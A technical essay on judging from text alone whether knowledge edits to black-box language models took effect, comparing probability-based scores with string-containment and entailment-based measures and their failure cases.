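# Judging from text alone whether a knowledge edit to a language model took effect

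## Knowledge edits, and what is lost when a model returns only text

A knowledge edit is a change meant to replace a language model's answer about a single fact with a new one. Developers want such edits because facts change after a model's training ends, and retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is expensive. Researchers developed most editing methods, and most tests of whether an edit took effect, on open models, whose weights and probabilities anyone can inspect. But many models in daily use are available only through a company's interface, which takes in text and returns text. An evaluator checking whether an edit worked on such a black-box model has little evidence besides the wording of its replies.

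Researchers in this field represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, write an edit as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where the new answer $o^*$ replaces the old answer $o$ while the subject $s$ and the relation $r$ stay fixed. In one of their test cases, the subject is Howard Glacier, the relation is the continent where it lies, the old answer is Antarctica and the new answer is Europe. The new answer is deliberately false. A model may already have learned a true replacement in training, so giving that answer after the edit would not show that the edit worked, whereas hardly any model will place Howard Glacier in Europe unless something has made it do so.

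### Questions the edit should and should not change

An edit should change more than the model's completion of one sentence. A query is in-scope if the edit should change its answer, and in-scope queries are either simple or rephrased. A simple query keeps the wording of the edit ("Howard Glacier is located in the continent…"), while a rephrased query asks for the same fact in other words ("On which continent would a traveller find Howard Glacier?"). A query is out-of-scope if the edit should not change its answer. Out-of-scope queries are most useful when the edited model could easily get them wrong. For example, Beardmore Glacier is also in Antarctica, so a model edited to place Howard Glacier in Europe may wrongly place Beardmore Glacier there too.

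Two datasets supply most of these questions. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with one false fact to insert and usually two paraphrased prompts and ten "neighbourhood" prompts. They adapted ParaRel, an existing collection of paraphrased factual prompts, and scraped Wikidata, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). The neighbourhood prompts are the out-of-scope queries, which share the edit's relation and old answer and differ only in the subject, as Beardmore Glacier does. The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is an older question-answering set. Crowd workers wrote its questions, and its rephrasings come from translating the questions into another language and back. Its out-of-scope queries are random, so a question about who designed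 a video game may be used to check an edit about a glacier.

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a small open model, with several methods and measured the spillover on zsRE and CounterFact. On zsRE, accuracy on the unrelated question was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards, whatever the method. On CounterFact, fine-tuning a single layer cut the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the old answer was more probable than the new one from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two measures differ, but the same sort of edit that looked harmless on random questions did obvious damage on neighbouring ones. A stable out-of-scope score on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an edit left other facts unchanged.

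An evaluator who can't see probabilities also has to establish from text which facts the model held before the edit. For their tests on ChatGPT, Song and colleagues drew 500 simple, 500 rephrased and 500 out-of-scope queries from each dataset. They kept an in-scope query only if ChatGPT's original reply contained the old answer, and an out-of-scope query only if the original reply was free of error. Without that filter, an edit could appear to succeed on a question that the model had never answered with the old fact.

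### Scores computed from probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual measures of editing start there. Write $P(o^*)$ and $P(o)$ for the probabilities that the edited model gives the new and the old answer as the continuation of a prompt. Meng and colleagues define an efficacy score and an efficacy magnitude:

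$$ES = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[P(o^*) > P(o)]\big], \qquad EM = \mathbb{E}\big[P(o^*) - P(o)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all edits in the test. Rephrased queries use the same formulas. For neighbourhood queries, the inequality and the subtraction are reversed, because the old answer should be more probable than the new one. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) sets out the zsRE criterion alongside the CounterFact scores. The zsRE criterion is stricter because the correct answer must be the most probable of all answers, not just more probable than one alternative.

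| Score | Queries | How to compute it | What the model must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy score | Simple | Share of cases with $P(o^*) > P(o)$ | Which of two given answers is more probable |
| Efficacy magnitude | Simple | Mean of $P(o^*) - P(o)$ | Both probabilities |
| Rephrase score and magnitude | Rephrased | The same two formulas | The same |
| Neighbourhood score | Out-of-scope | Share of cases with $P(o) > P(o^*)$ | Which of two given answers is more probable |
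| Neighbourhood magnitude | Out-of-scope | Mean of $P(o) - P(o^*)$ | Both probabilities |
| zsRE accuracy | All three kinds | Share of cases where the correct answer is the most probable | The most probable answer |

These invented probabilities show how the three measures differ. Suppose one edit moves Howard Glacier from Antarctica to Europe, and the model then gives Europe a probability of 0.45 and Antarctica 0.30. This counts as a success for the efficacy score, with a difference of 0.15. A second edit moves the star cluster NGC 6604 from the constellation Serpens to Andromeda, and the model gives Andromeda 0.08, Serpens 0.05 and some third constellation 0.40. This also counts as a success, with a difference of 0.03. A third edit changes the nationality of Marcel Maupi from French to Italian, but the model gives Italian only 0.20 and French 0.60. This counts as a failure, with a difference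 of −0.40. The efficacy score is two out of three, or 67%. The efficacy magnitude is (0.15 + 0.03 − 0.40) / 3, or about −0.07. By the zsRE criterion only the glacier edit succeeded, so accuracy is 33%.

The star cluster edit passes the efficacy test, yet a user who asked the question would most likely see a constellation that is neither the old answer nor the new one. Neighbourhood scores can also make an edit look better than it is. If the probability of Europe for Beardmore Glacier rises from 0.01 to 0.35 while Antarctica stays at 0.50, the query still counts as undisturbed.

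Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer the higher probability in 22.2% of the CounterFact cases that Meng and colleagues tried, so the efficacy score does not start from zero. To account for both success and damage, they combine the efficacy, rephrase and neighbourhood scores in a harmonic mean, which is low when any one of them is low. One version of MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict the needed weight changes, scored 100% on efficacy and 97.0% on rephrased prompts but only 5.5% on neighbourhood prompts, which gave it a combined score of 14.9.

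Some evaluators make the neighbourhood test harder by putting the edit in front of the question. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) gives an example in which the model reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and must then complete a sentence about where the Louvre is. A model that repeats the city it has just read will fail.

Without access to probabilities, an evaluator cannot measure how strongly an edit took effect. A reply of "Europe" looks the same whether the model gave Europe a probability of 0.45 or 0.99, and a model may reply "Antarctica" even when the edit very nearly succeeded. Text is still worth evaluating because it is what users actually get. Gangadhar and Stratos fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on 10,000 CounterFact edits at once and obtained a combined score of 86.5, slightly above the 85.8 of MEMIT, a specialised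 editing method. But a measure of fluency that drops when text becomes repetitive fell from 622.4 in the unedited model to 352.0 in the fine-tuned one. The efficacy, rephrase and neighbourhood scores alone would not have revealed this problem. They could repair most of the damage by also training on Wikipedia text, which slightly lowered the editing score.

### What commercial interfaces disclose

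Black-box access is a matter of degree, because some companies return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) along with the text. Their availability was patchy in late 2026.

OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the reply and of alternative tokens at the same position. Whether a model accepts this option depends on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the option unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so an evaluator can get only text from them.

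Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models and then withdrew them from the newest ones within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* say it worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 until the interface suddenly began to return an error. In August 2026 another user, J_Kvt, reported the same problem in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* and noted that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities. The reply on Google's forum said this was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The October 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still documents the option, with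 between 1 and 20 candidate tokens at each step, but does not list the models that support it.

That leaves the older generation, which Google is phasing out. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers already using them, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's changelog, reports that Google announced their deprecation on 1 December. The forum reply predates Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, so it doesn't establish anything about the Gemini 4 models.

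An interface that returns probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and a short list of alternatives still supplies less than the formulas require. The efficacy magnitude requires the probabilities of two particular answers, however unlikely they are. If Europe appears among the top 20 candidates and Antarctica does not, the evaluator knows that Europe is more probable, which is enough for the efficacy score, but can only put an upper bound on the probability of Antarctica. If neither appears, the evaluator can determine neither the score nor the magnitude. Answers that begin with the same token, such as New York and New Delhi, must be compared at a later token, where the interface gives probabilities only for continuations of the text the model wrote. With an open model, the evaluator can feed in each answer and score every token of it, a procedure called teacher forcing.

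### Changed output or changed knowledge

People can edit what a model says without access to its internals. The simplest method is to state the new fact in the prompt, for example that Howard Glacier is in Europe, and then ask the question. IKE, a form of in-context editing, adds worked demonstrations to the prompt (32 in the experiments of Song and colleagues) to show the model when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it. SERAC keeps the edits in a separate memory, and a classifier checks whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a substitute model answers; otherwise the original model does. In postEdit, the method that Song and colleagues propose, the original model replies first, and a smaller model then rewrites the affected words or passes the reply on unchanged. Where a provider sells fine-tuning, a customer can also submit training examples and receive a version of the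 model with altered weights. Gangadhar and Stratos suggest submitting the edits themselves, paraphrases of them, and some unrelated facts that should stay as they are.

Only fine-tuning changes what the model has stored. The other four methods leave the weights unchanged, and without the additions the model would still place Howard Glacier in Antarctica if asked in a fresh conversation. With postEdit, the model gives that answer every time, and the smaller model then changes the word to "Europe". All five methods score the same on a test that looks for "Europe" in the final reply.

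A text-based test can easily appear to show that the model's own stored knowledge changed when it shows only that the output of the whole system did. Song and colleagues' definition concerns output, since it refers to replies before and after the edit. Output is probably all that matters to a company that wants its customer-service assistant to give the current price. Meng and colleagues wanted to change the stored knowledge, which matters to anyone who needs the new fact to hold up outside the system that delivers it. An evaluator who controls the system can at least remove the prompt, or read the reply before postEdit processes it. An outsider who sees only the finished reply can do neither, and may not know that the system uses a prompt or postEdit.

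Changing the weights does not settle the second question either. Meng and colleagues used MEND, which changes the weights, to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. When the prompt mentioned expertise, the edited model wrote that Curie's expertise was in medicine. When the prompt mentioned his collaborators, it paired him with the physicist Henri Becquerel and credited them both with discovering the neutron. Meng and colleagues call the first kind of reply regurgitation, meaning that the model produces the target word when the prompt calls for it but otherwise still writes about Curie as a physicist.

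## Searching the output for the old and new answers

The simplest way to check an edit from text is to search the output for the old and new answers. A containment check tests whether a given answer appears anywhere in the output as a string. In *Assessing and Post-Processing Black Box Large Language Models for Knowledge Editing* (WWW 2025), Song and colleagues combine two such checks in their Textual Editing score (TE).

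The evaluator converts the reply and both answers to lowercase, tests whether each answer occurs in the reply, and averages the two results. Let $y$ be the reply after the edit, and let $c(a, y)$ equal 1 when the string $a$ occurs in $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formulas for a single query are then:

$$TE_{\text{in-scope}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(o^*, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - c(o, y)\big)$$

$$TE_{\text{out-of-scope}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(o, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - c(o^*, y)\big)$$

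A reply to an in-scope query earns half a point for containing the new answer and half a point for lacking the old one. For out-of-scope queries, the reply earns half a point for containing the old answer and half a point for lacking the new one. The test score is the mean over all its queries. Computing it requires no second model and almost no time, and repeating the calculation on the same replies gives the same score.

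| Answers found in the reply | In-scope TE | Out-of-scope TE |
|---|---|---|
| New answer only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old answer only | 0 | 1 |

The out-of-scope formula suits CounterFact, whose neighbourhood queries share the edit's old answer. If the edit leaves the model's answer about Beardmore Glacier unchanged, the reply contains "Antarctica" but not "Europe" and gets 1. zsRE's out-of-scope queries are random, and the formula doesn't work for them. Suppose the evaluator checks the glacier edit by asking who designed the video game Too Human, and the model correctly names Denis Dyack. Song and colleagues' published pseudocode defines the old answer as the object of the edited fact, which is "Antarctica" here. The reply doesn't contain that word, so it gets 0.5, the same score as a reply that named the wrong designer.

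Song and colleagues' released code may work differently. They write that postEdit and SERAC excel on zsRE's out-of-scope queries. That would be an odd description if half of the editing score could hardly rise above 0.5. Their entailment-based score also uses the model's own earlier answer at this point. Anyone reproducing the zsRE figures should check which string the code searches for. The sensible choice is the model's pre-edit answer to the same query, which on CounterFact is also the old answer.

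### Five replies about one glacier

After the glacier edit, an evaluator who asks which continent Howard Glacier is in might get any of these replies:

| Reply | New answer | Old answer | TE | Did the edit take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Europe." | Present | Absent | 1 | Yes |
| "It is in Europe, not Antarctica." | Present | Present | 0.5 | Yes |
| "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | Absent | Absent | 0.5 | No answer |
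| "Antarctica." | Absent | Present | 0 | No |
| "Some say Europe, but that is false." | Present | Absent | 1 | No |

"It is in Europe, not Antarctica" is correct and more explicit than "Europe", but it gets the same score as a refusal. "Some say Europe, but that is false" gets the highest score even though it rejects the new fact. The mean TE is 0.6, although only two of the five replies state the new fact.

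A correct reply can reasonably mention the old answer when the edit reflects a change in the world. If an edit updates Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, a helpful reply might be "Messi plays for Inter Miami, having left Paris Saint-Germain", which TE scores 0.5.

The score for a refusal depends on its wording. "I can't answer that" gets 0.5 because it names neither answer, but "I can't confirm that Howard Glacier is in Europe" gets 1 because it repeats the new answer and leaves out the old one. This matters most for in-context editing, where the model can easily quote the new fact from the prompt while declining to accept it. When Song and colleagues applied IKE to the open model LLaMA2-70B-chat, its performance dropped significantly. They found that the edits conflicted with what the model already knew, and that it frequently refused to answer based on them. TE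 may understate that drop because it can give a refusal half or full credit.

An evaluator could handle some denials with a rule that ignores any match directly after "not". This rule correctly ignores "Antarctica" in "Europe, not Antarctica", but it still counts "Europe" in "Some say Europe, but that is false", where the denial comes after the match. A looser rule that discards any match near "not" or "false" would catch that denial, but it would also discard the new answer, "Europe", in the first example. String rules can't reliably determine what a negation applies to, which is one reason to test entailment instead.

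### What the average conceals

Replies with both answers and replies with neither earn the same 0.5, so in-scope TE depends on only two of the four cases. If $a$ is the share of replies with the new answer only and $d$ is the share with the old answer only, then

$$TE = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - d) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - d)$$

Suppose that after an edit, one system gives the new answer cleanly in 60% of its replies and refuses in the other 40%. Its TE is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Another system gives the new answer cleanly in 80% of its replies and the old answer in the other 20%, so its TE is also 0.8. A company that has just changed its prices would want to know whether its system sometimes refuses to answer or sometimes gives the old price, but these two systems have the same score.

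Under this formula, a published TE score also gives only a range for the share of clean successes. If TE is $t$, that share is between $2t - 1$ and $t$. At 0.95, the range is 90% to 95%, and the ambiguity hardly matters. At 0.7, it is 40% to 70%, so two methods with the same score could differ greatly in how often they succeed.

A system that refuses every question scores 0.5 on every kind of query. Song and colleagues give simple, rephrased and out-of-scope queries equal weight in their averages, so this system would score 0.5 overall on CounterFact. An unedited model would score lower, averaging 0.33, because it would get 0 on both in-scope kinds (simple and rephrased) and 1 on the out-of-scope kind.

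Refusals are common enough that an evaluator has to account for them. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves Messi to a club in another country, for instance, his country of residence may have to change too. They sorted 200 failures from each combination of three open models and two editing methods. The methods were ROME, which changes the weights, and a simple form of in-context editing that begins the prompt with "Imagine that".

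| Model and method | Original answer | Abstention, such as "unknown" | Wrong or unrelated answer | TE these failures would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% | 0.34 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% | 0.38 |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% | 0.45 |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% | 0.40 |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% | 0.45 |

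The last column is calculated from their percentages, assuming that the abstentions and wrong answers contained neither the old nor the new answer. All these replies were failures, yet the set would score between 0.34 and 0.45 on TE, and the models that abstained most would score highest. Cohen and colleagues also looked at 100 questions about logical consequences of an edit. GPT-3, a closed model, abstained on 49% of them and LLaMA on 28%.

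An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the four cases separately. The two checks already provide the data, although systems are harder to rank on four numbers than on one. If a single number is necessary, joint success is better than TE. It is the share of in-scope replies that contain the new answer and lack the old one, so the two systems described above score 60% and 80%, and abstentions don't count as successes. But it wrongly counts "It is in Europe, not Antarctica" as a failure and "Some say Europe, but that is false" as a success. For the five glacier replies, joint success is 40%, which matches the true rate only because those two errors cancel out. Replies that contain both answers are worth reading by hand because some are correct and others are confused.

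Song and colleagues also used TE to filter the training data for postEdit, one of the methods they used it to compare. They had GPT-4 write edited replies to train postEdit's rewriting model, then deleted every example that scored less than 1 on either TE or its entailment-based counterpart. The rewriting model therefore learned only from replies that contain the new answer and omit the old one. They trained SERAC's substitute model on GPT-4's edited replies too, but IKE involves no such training. Some of postEdit's lead over IKE on TE may come from having learned the style of reply that scores well on it.

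### Answers inside other words

Converting everything to lowercase lets the check find "EUROPE", but it also creates false matches. "Mali" then matches part of "Somalia", and "Oman" matches part of "Romania". If an edit moves a town from Somalia to Mali, the unedited reply "Somalia" contains both answers and scores 0.5 instead of 0. If the edit goes from Mali to Somalia, the correct reply "Somalia" scores 0.5 instead of 1, and no reply that names Somalia can score higher. An edit from Java to JavaScript has the same problem even if the check keeps capitals. Numbers cause even more trouble because they can match part of any longer number. If the new answer is the shirt number 9, any reply that mentions 1998 will match.

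The subject's name can also cause a match. One of Song and colleagues' test edits changes the language that the program CLPython is written in from Lisp to JavaScript. If they had chosen Python instead of JavaScript, a search would have found the new answer in every reply that repeated the program's name.

The usual fix is to require word boundaries, so that a match counts only if no letter or digit touches either end. This removes the false matches for Mali, Oman, Java, the shirt number and CLPython. It does not help with an edit from Guinea to Papua New Guinea, where the old answer is a whole word within the new one. It also removes some useful matches, such as "Europe" in "a European glacier" and "Italian" in "the Italians". Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so the evaluator needs another program to split the text into words first.

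The evaluator can catch many of these cases before the test by searching for each answer inside the other answer and inside the question, then dropping or rewriting any edit that produces a match. Dropping edits makes the test set smaller, and may make it less representative if some relations, such as those with numbers as answers, lose more edits than others.

### Other names for the same answer

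A containment check also misses answers in unexpected wording. Song and colleagues' edit of Marcel Maupi's nationality replaces "French" with "Italian". The replies "He came from Italy", a success, and "He came from France", a failure, contain neither string, so both get 0.5. Missed matches therefore take half a point from successes and give half a point to failures, which pushes TE towards the middle and makes good and bad methods look more alike.

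People's names vary in the same way. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, note that "Lionel Messi" may appear as "Leo Messi", "Lionel Andrés Messi" or just "Messi". They used containment to grade long answers from chat models and compared the results with human grading. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, containment accepted 61.8% of the answers from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, while human graders accepted 78.8%. The models they tested date from April 2023, but a string search has the same difficulty with a newer model that words its answers freely.

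A model may also answer in another language, so a search for "Europe" would miss the German answer "Howard Glacier liegt in Europa". Dates have many formats, so a search for "4 July 1976" misses "July 4, 1976" and "1976-07-04". Software can convert dates to one format, but 04/07/1976 could mean either 7 April or 4 July.

The check misses some traces of the old answer because they are related words rather than other names for it. ChatGPT's original reply put Howard Glacier in Antarctica, in the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula, and postEdit changed both parts. An editor that replaced only "Antarctica" with "Europe" would have put the glacier in Europe, on the Antarctic Peninsula, and still scored 1 on TE. In another case from the paper, an edit moves the formation of the band I Am Kloot from Manchester to Bilbao. postEdit also changed "England" to "Spain", but "Bilbao, England" would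 have scored 1 too.

Alias lists fix the simpler cases. The evaluator collects the accepted names for each answer and counts a match with any of them. For TE, the lists have to cover both answers, since adding aliases for only the new answer can only raise the in-scope score, and adding them for only the old answer can only lower it. The lists take work to compile, and short aliases can again match inside other words. For example, "US" is a reasonable alias for the United States, but its lowercase form occurs in "Russia", "Australia" and "because". Requiring word boundaries removes those matches but still counts the pronoun in "let us know". Making the match case-sensitive for short aliases helps exclude the pronoun.

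Other aliases are ambiguous. "Congo" may refer to either of two countries, so it is useless for an edit that replaces one with the other. A surname is risky when the question is about a relative. If an edit concerns the father of Jack Depp and the alias list for Johnny Depp includes "Depp", the reply "The father of Jack Depp is unknown" will match.

### Several true answers, and long replies

TE assumes that a question has one right answer before the edit and one after it, but many relations allow several. When asked what the Football Association of Malaysia is affiliated with, ChatGPT listed the Asian Football Confederation and FIFA, the world governing body. Song and colleagues' edit replaces FIFA with the Avengers. If the edited model mentions only the Asian Football Confederation, the reply contains neither the old nor the new answer and scores 0.5. The evaluator cannot tell whether the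 edit failed or the model mentioned an affiliation that the edit had not changed.

Some edits should add an answer without removing the existing ones. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, Nicholas Carminowe is added to the siblings of the musician Prince, and the model should still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling. If an evaluator treated Tyka Nelson as the old answer, a reply that correctly listed both would lose half a point under TE. For such edits, the evaluator should check for the new answer and all the earlier ones.

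Long replies give either string more chances to appear. If a model always gives the new answer, and each sentence of its reply has an independent 5% chance of mentioning the old one in passing, then 5% of one-sentence replies contain both answers and TE is 0.975. With ten sentences, 40% do and TE falls to 0.80, though the edit is no weaker. Methods that produce short replies therefore have an advantage. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the reply under IKE was the single word "Italian", which leaves no room for the old answer. Length also varies between datasets. In their samples, ChatGPT's original replies were on average 2.3 times as long for CounterFact as for zsRE.

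A long reply may also contain the right string without giving it as the answer. A model asked about Howard Glacier might reply that scientists from Europe mapped it and that it lies near the South Pole. That reply scores 1 on TE because it contains "Europe" and lacks "Antarctica", although it does not place the glacier in Europe.

Extracting the final answer before matching removes much of this noise. The evaluator can ask the model to end with a line that gives only the answer, or can supply worked examples in a fixed format, and then search only that answer. *PokeMQA* (2023) does this for questions that take two to four steps. A structured prompt makes the model break each question into smaller ones and state every intermediate answer in a machine-readable form. An additional score, hop-wise answering accuracy, counts a question as solved only if the whole chain matches the expected one.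 This catches a model that reaches the right answer by a wrong route, but it also repeats the alias problem at every step. If the model words each correct answer as expected 95% of the time, a fully correct four-step chain passes only 81% of the time.

Extraction has other drawbacks. Some models ignore the format, and the evaluator then has to decide whether a reply the program cannot parse counts as a failed edit. The test also measures only the extracted answer, whereas a user who asks an ordinary question reads the whole reply. If a reply contains a paragraph about Antarctica and then ends with "Answer: Europe", the extracted answer makes the edit look more successful than the full reply does.

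### How two benchmarks match answers

RippleEdits and MQuAKE (2023) both test the consequences of edits, but they use different matching rules. MQuAKE consists of questions whose answers depend on an edited fact combined with one or more other facts. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is.

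In RippleEdits, a reply is correct if any alias of the expected answer appears in the generated text, which Cohen and colleagues limit to 20 tokens. If several answers are true, the reply only has to match one. The model could therefore forget all but one of Prince's earlier siblings and still pass the test of whether the edit preserved them. The rule doesn't require the old answer to be absent. Of the five glacier replies, it would accept "Europe", "It is in Europe, not Antarctica" and "Some say Europe, but that is false".

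*MQuAKE* instead defines success as an output equal to the new answer, and uses worked examples in the prompt to get the model to answer in the right format. Of the five replies, only "Europe" would pass, provided that the evaluator strips the full stop. Exact matching avoids the errors caused by negation, substrings and long replies, but it also rejects "the continent of Europe". The definition does not mention aliases, so a script that followed it literally would also reject "USA" for "United States of America". MQuAKE is more lenient in another respect, because it words each question three ways and the model needs to get only one of them right. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) still used exact matching on a subset of 3,000 questions from this benchmark.

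Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and editing method. Scores within RippleEdits can also be hard to compare, because it tests the consequences of an edit only if the model first gives the new answer to the direct question. If this first check wrongly rejects a reply, the edit and all its follow-up questions are left out of the score. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to 100 edits, using two conventional models and models that generate text by filling in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. The scores rested on between 18 and 99 edits, depending on the condition, and the paper warns against comparing them without accounting for this difference.

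No matching rule helps if the expected answer is wrong. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited MQuAKE's 3,000-question subset and found that many of its edits interfere with other questions. One edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the USA, while an unedited question still expects an answer based on his original citizenship. A model that applies the edit consistently is marked wrong on that question. With 100 edits in force, they found this kind of conflict in 2,013 unedited questions. MQuAKE's original protocol avoids these conflicts by testing only the edited questions, but when all 3,000 edits are in force, 998 of the edited questions conflict with one another.

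Zhong and colleagues also found 672 questions that had lost information when a language model turned them into ordinary English. One should have been about the religion associated with Albert Mohler's employer, but all three of its wordings are about Mohler's own religion. They corrected the dataset and had a larger model rewrite every question. With any dataset, an evaluator who applies many edits at once has to work out each question's expected answer from all of those edits, including the ones made for other questions.

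## Testing whether the output entails the new fact

A string search misjudges "Some say Europe, but that is false" because it ignores what the sentence means. Song and colleagues' Semantic Editing score (SE) keeps the arithmetic of TE but replaces each string match with a judgment of meaning from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts one that it rules out, and is neutral towards one that it leaves open. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) give the example that "John did not visit PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA" but is neutral towards "John visited PlaceB".

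Developers build an NLI classifier by taking a language model already trained on ordinary text and training it further on pairs of texts that people have labelled. The classifier reads both texts together and outputs a probability for each of the three labels, and training raises the probability of the correct one. Song and colleagues used a version of ALBERT, a model that classifies text instead of writing it. Its training pairs came from four collections. SNLI's premises are photo captions, MNLI's come from many kinds of written and spoken English, FEVER pairs claims with text from Wikipedia, and ANLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. Nie's *roberta large snli mnli fever anli R1 R2 R3 nli* documents a related model with the same training data. Its example pairs a premise about two women embracing while holding takeaway packages with a hypothesis about men fighting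 outside a deli.

### From two verdicts to a score

To compute SE for the glacier edit, the evaluator joins the query to the reply, which gives a premise such as "Which continent is Howard Glacier in? Europe." The new and old facts, written as sentences, are the hypotheses: "Howard Glacier is in Europe" and "Howard Glacier is in Antarctica". The NLI model judges the premise against each of them. Let $[x, y]$ be the query joined to the reply, let $t^*$ and $t$ be the new and old facts, and let $e(p, h)$ equal 1 when $p$ entails $h$ and 0 otherwise. Then:

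$$SE_{\text{in-scope}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e([x,y], t^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - e([x,y], t)\big)$$

$$SE_{\text{out-of-scope}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e([x,y], t_o) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - e([x,y], t^*)\big)$$

Here $t_o$ is the fact that the model gave in its original reply to the out-of-scope query.

The premise has to include the query because "Europe." on its own entails nothing about a glacier. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which describes a way to group a model's answers by meaning, also puts the question before every answer because "London" alone is ambiguous. A full-sentence reply often names its subject, but an edited model may well reply with a single word.

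Using the model's own earlier answer as $t_o$ solves TE's problem with zsRE's random questions. If the model names Denis Dyack as the designer of Too Human both before and after the glacier edit, the later answer entails the earlier one and implies nothing about Howard Glacier, so it scores 1.

The exact wording of $t_o$ in the code is uncertain. Song and colleagues' pseudocode describes it as equivalent to the query joined to the whole original reply. A shorter reply could then hardly ever pass, since "Antarctica" doesn't entail a paragraph about Beardmore Glacier's size and discovery. The code probably uses something shorter, because IKE's out-of-scope replies on CounterFact scored 85.3% on SE despite sharing little wording with the originals. That score is possible only if at least 70.6% of the replies entailed the hypothesis.

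### The five glacier replies again

The table shows the SE scores of the five replies from the previous section, based on the labels a correct NLI model would give. The last column shows a stricter score, in which a reply earns the second half-point only if it contradicts the old fact.

| Reply | New fact | Old fact | TE | SE | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Europe." | Entailment | Contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
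| "It is in Europe, not Antarctica." | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | Neutral | Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Antarctica." | Contradiction | Entailment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Some say Europe, but that is false." | Contradiction | Neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

SE gives full marks to the reply that mentions Antarctica only to deny it, and deducts half a point from the reply that rejects Europe. These differences cancel out, so TE and SE have the same mean even though they disagree on two of the five replies. Similar averages are therefore poor evidence that the two scores agree.

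SE can also handle most of the wording problems that cause errors in a string search. Any competent NLI model will treat "Leo Messi" and "Lionel Messi" as the same player, and won't infer "Mali" from "Somalia". A reply that European scientists mapped Howard Glacier near the South Pole scores 1 on TE, but it can score at most 0.5 on SE because it doesn't entail that the glacier is in Europe.

The entailment test still makes some errors. It gives full marks to "Bilbao, England" for the edit that moves a band's formation from Manchester to Bilbao, because the reply entails the new city and not the old one. It also fails replies that are correct but too general. "The band formed in Spain" is neutral towards "The band formed in Bilbao" because, as *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) explains, a hypothesis more specific than its premise adds information that the premise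 does not guarantee. An English NLI model also does not help with German replies such as "Howard Glacier liegt in Europa".

Refusals still score 0.5, as they do under TE. They are neutral towards both facts, so they get no credit for the new fact but get the half point for not entailing the old one. With an in-scope SE of 0.7, the share of clean successes could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 70%, as it could with a TE of 0.7.

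### Failing to entail is not contradicting

Song and colleagues write that the query and edited reply together should imply the new knowledge and contradict the old. Their formula is weaker, because a reply that is neutral toward the old fact also passes the check on it. Their NLI model outputs a separate probability for contradiction, so they could have tested for it.

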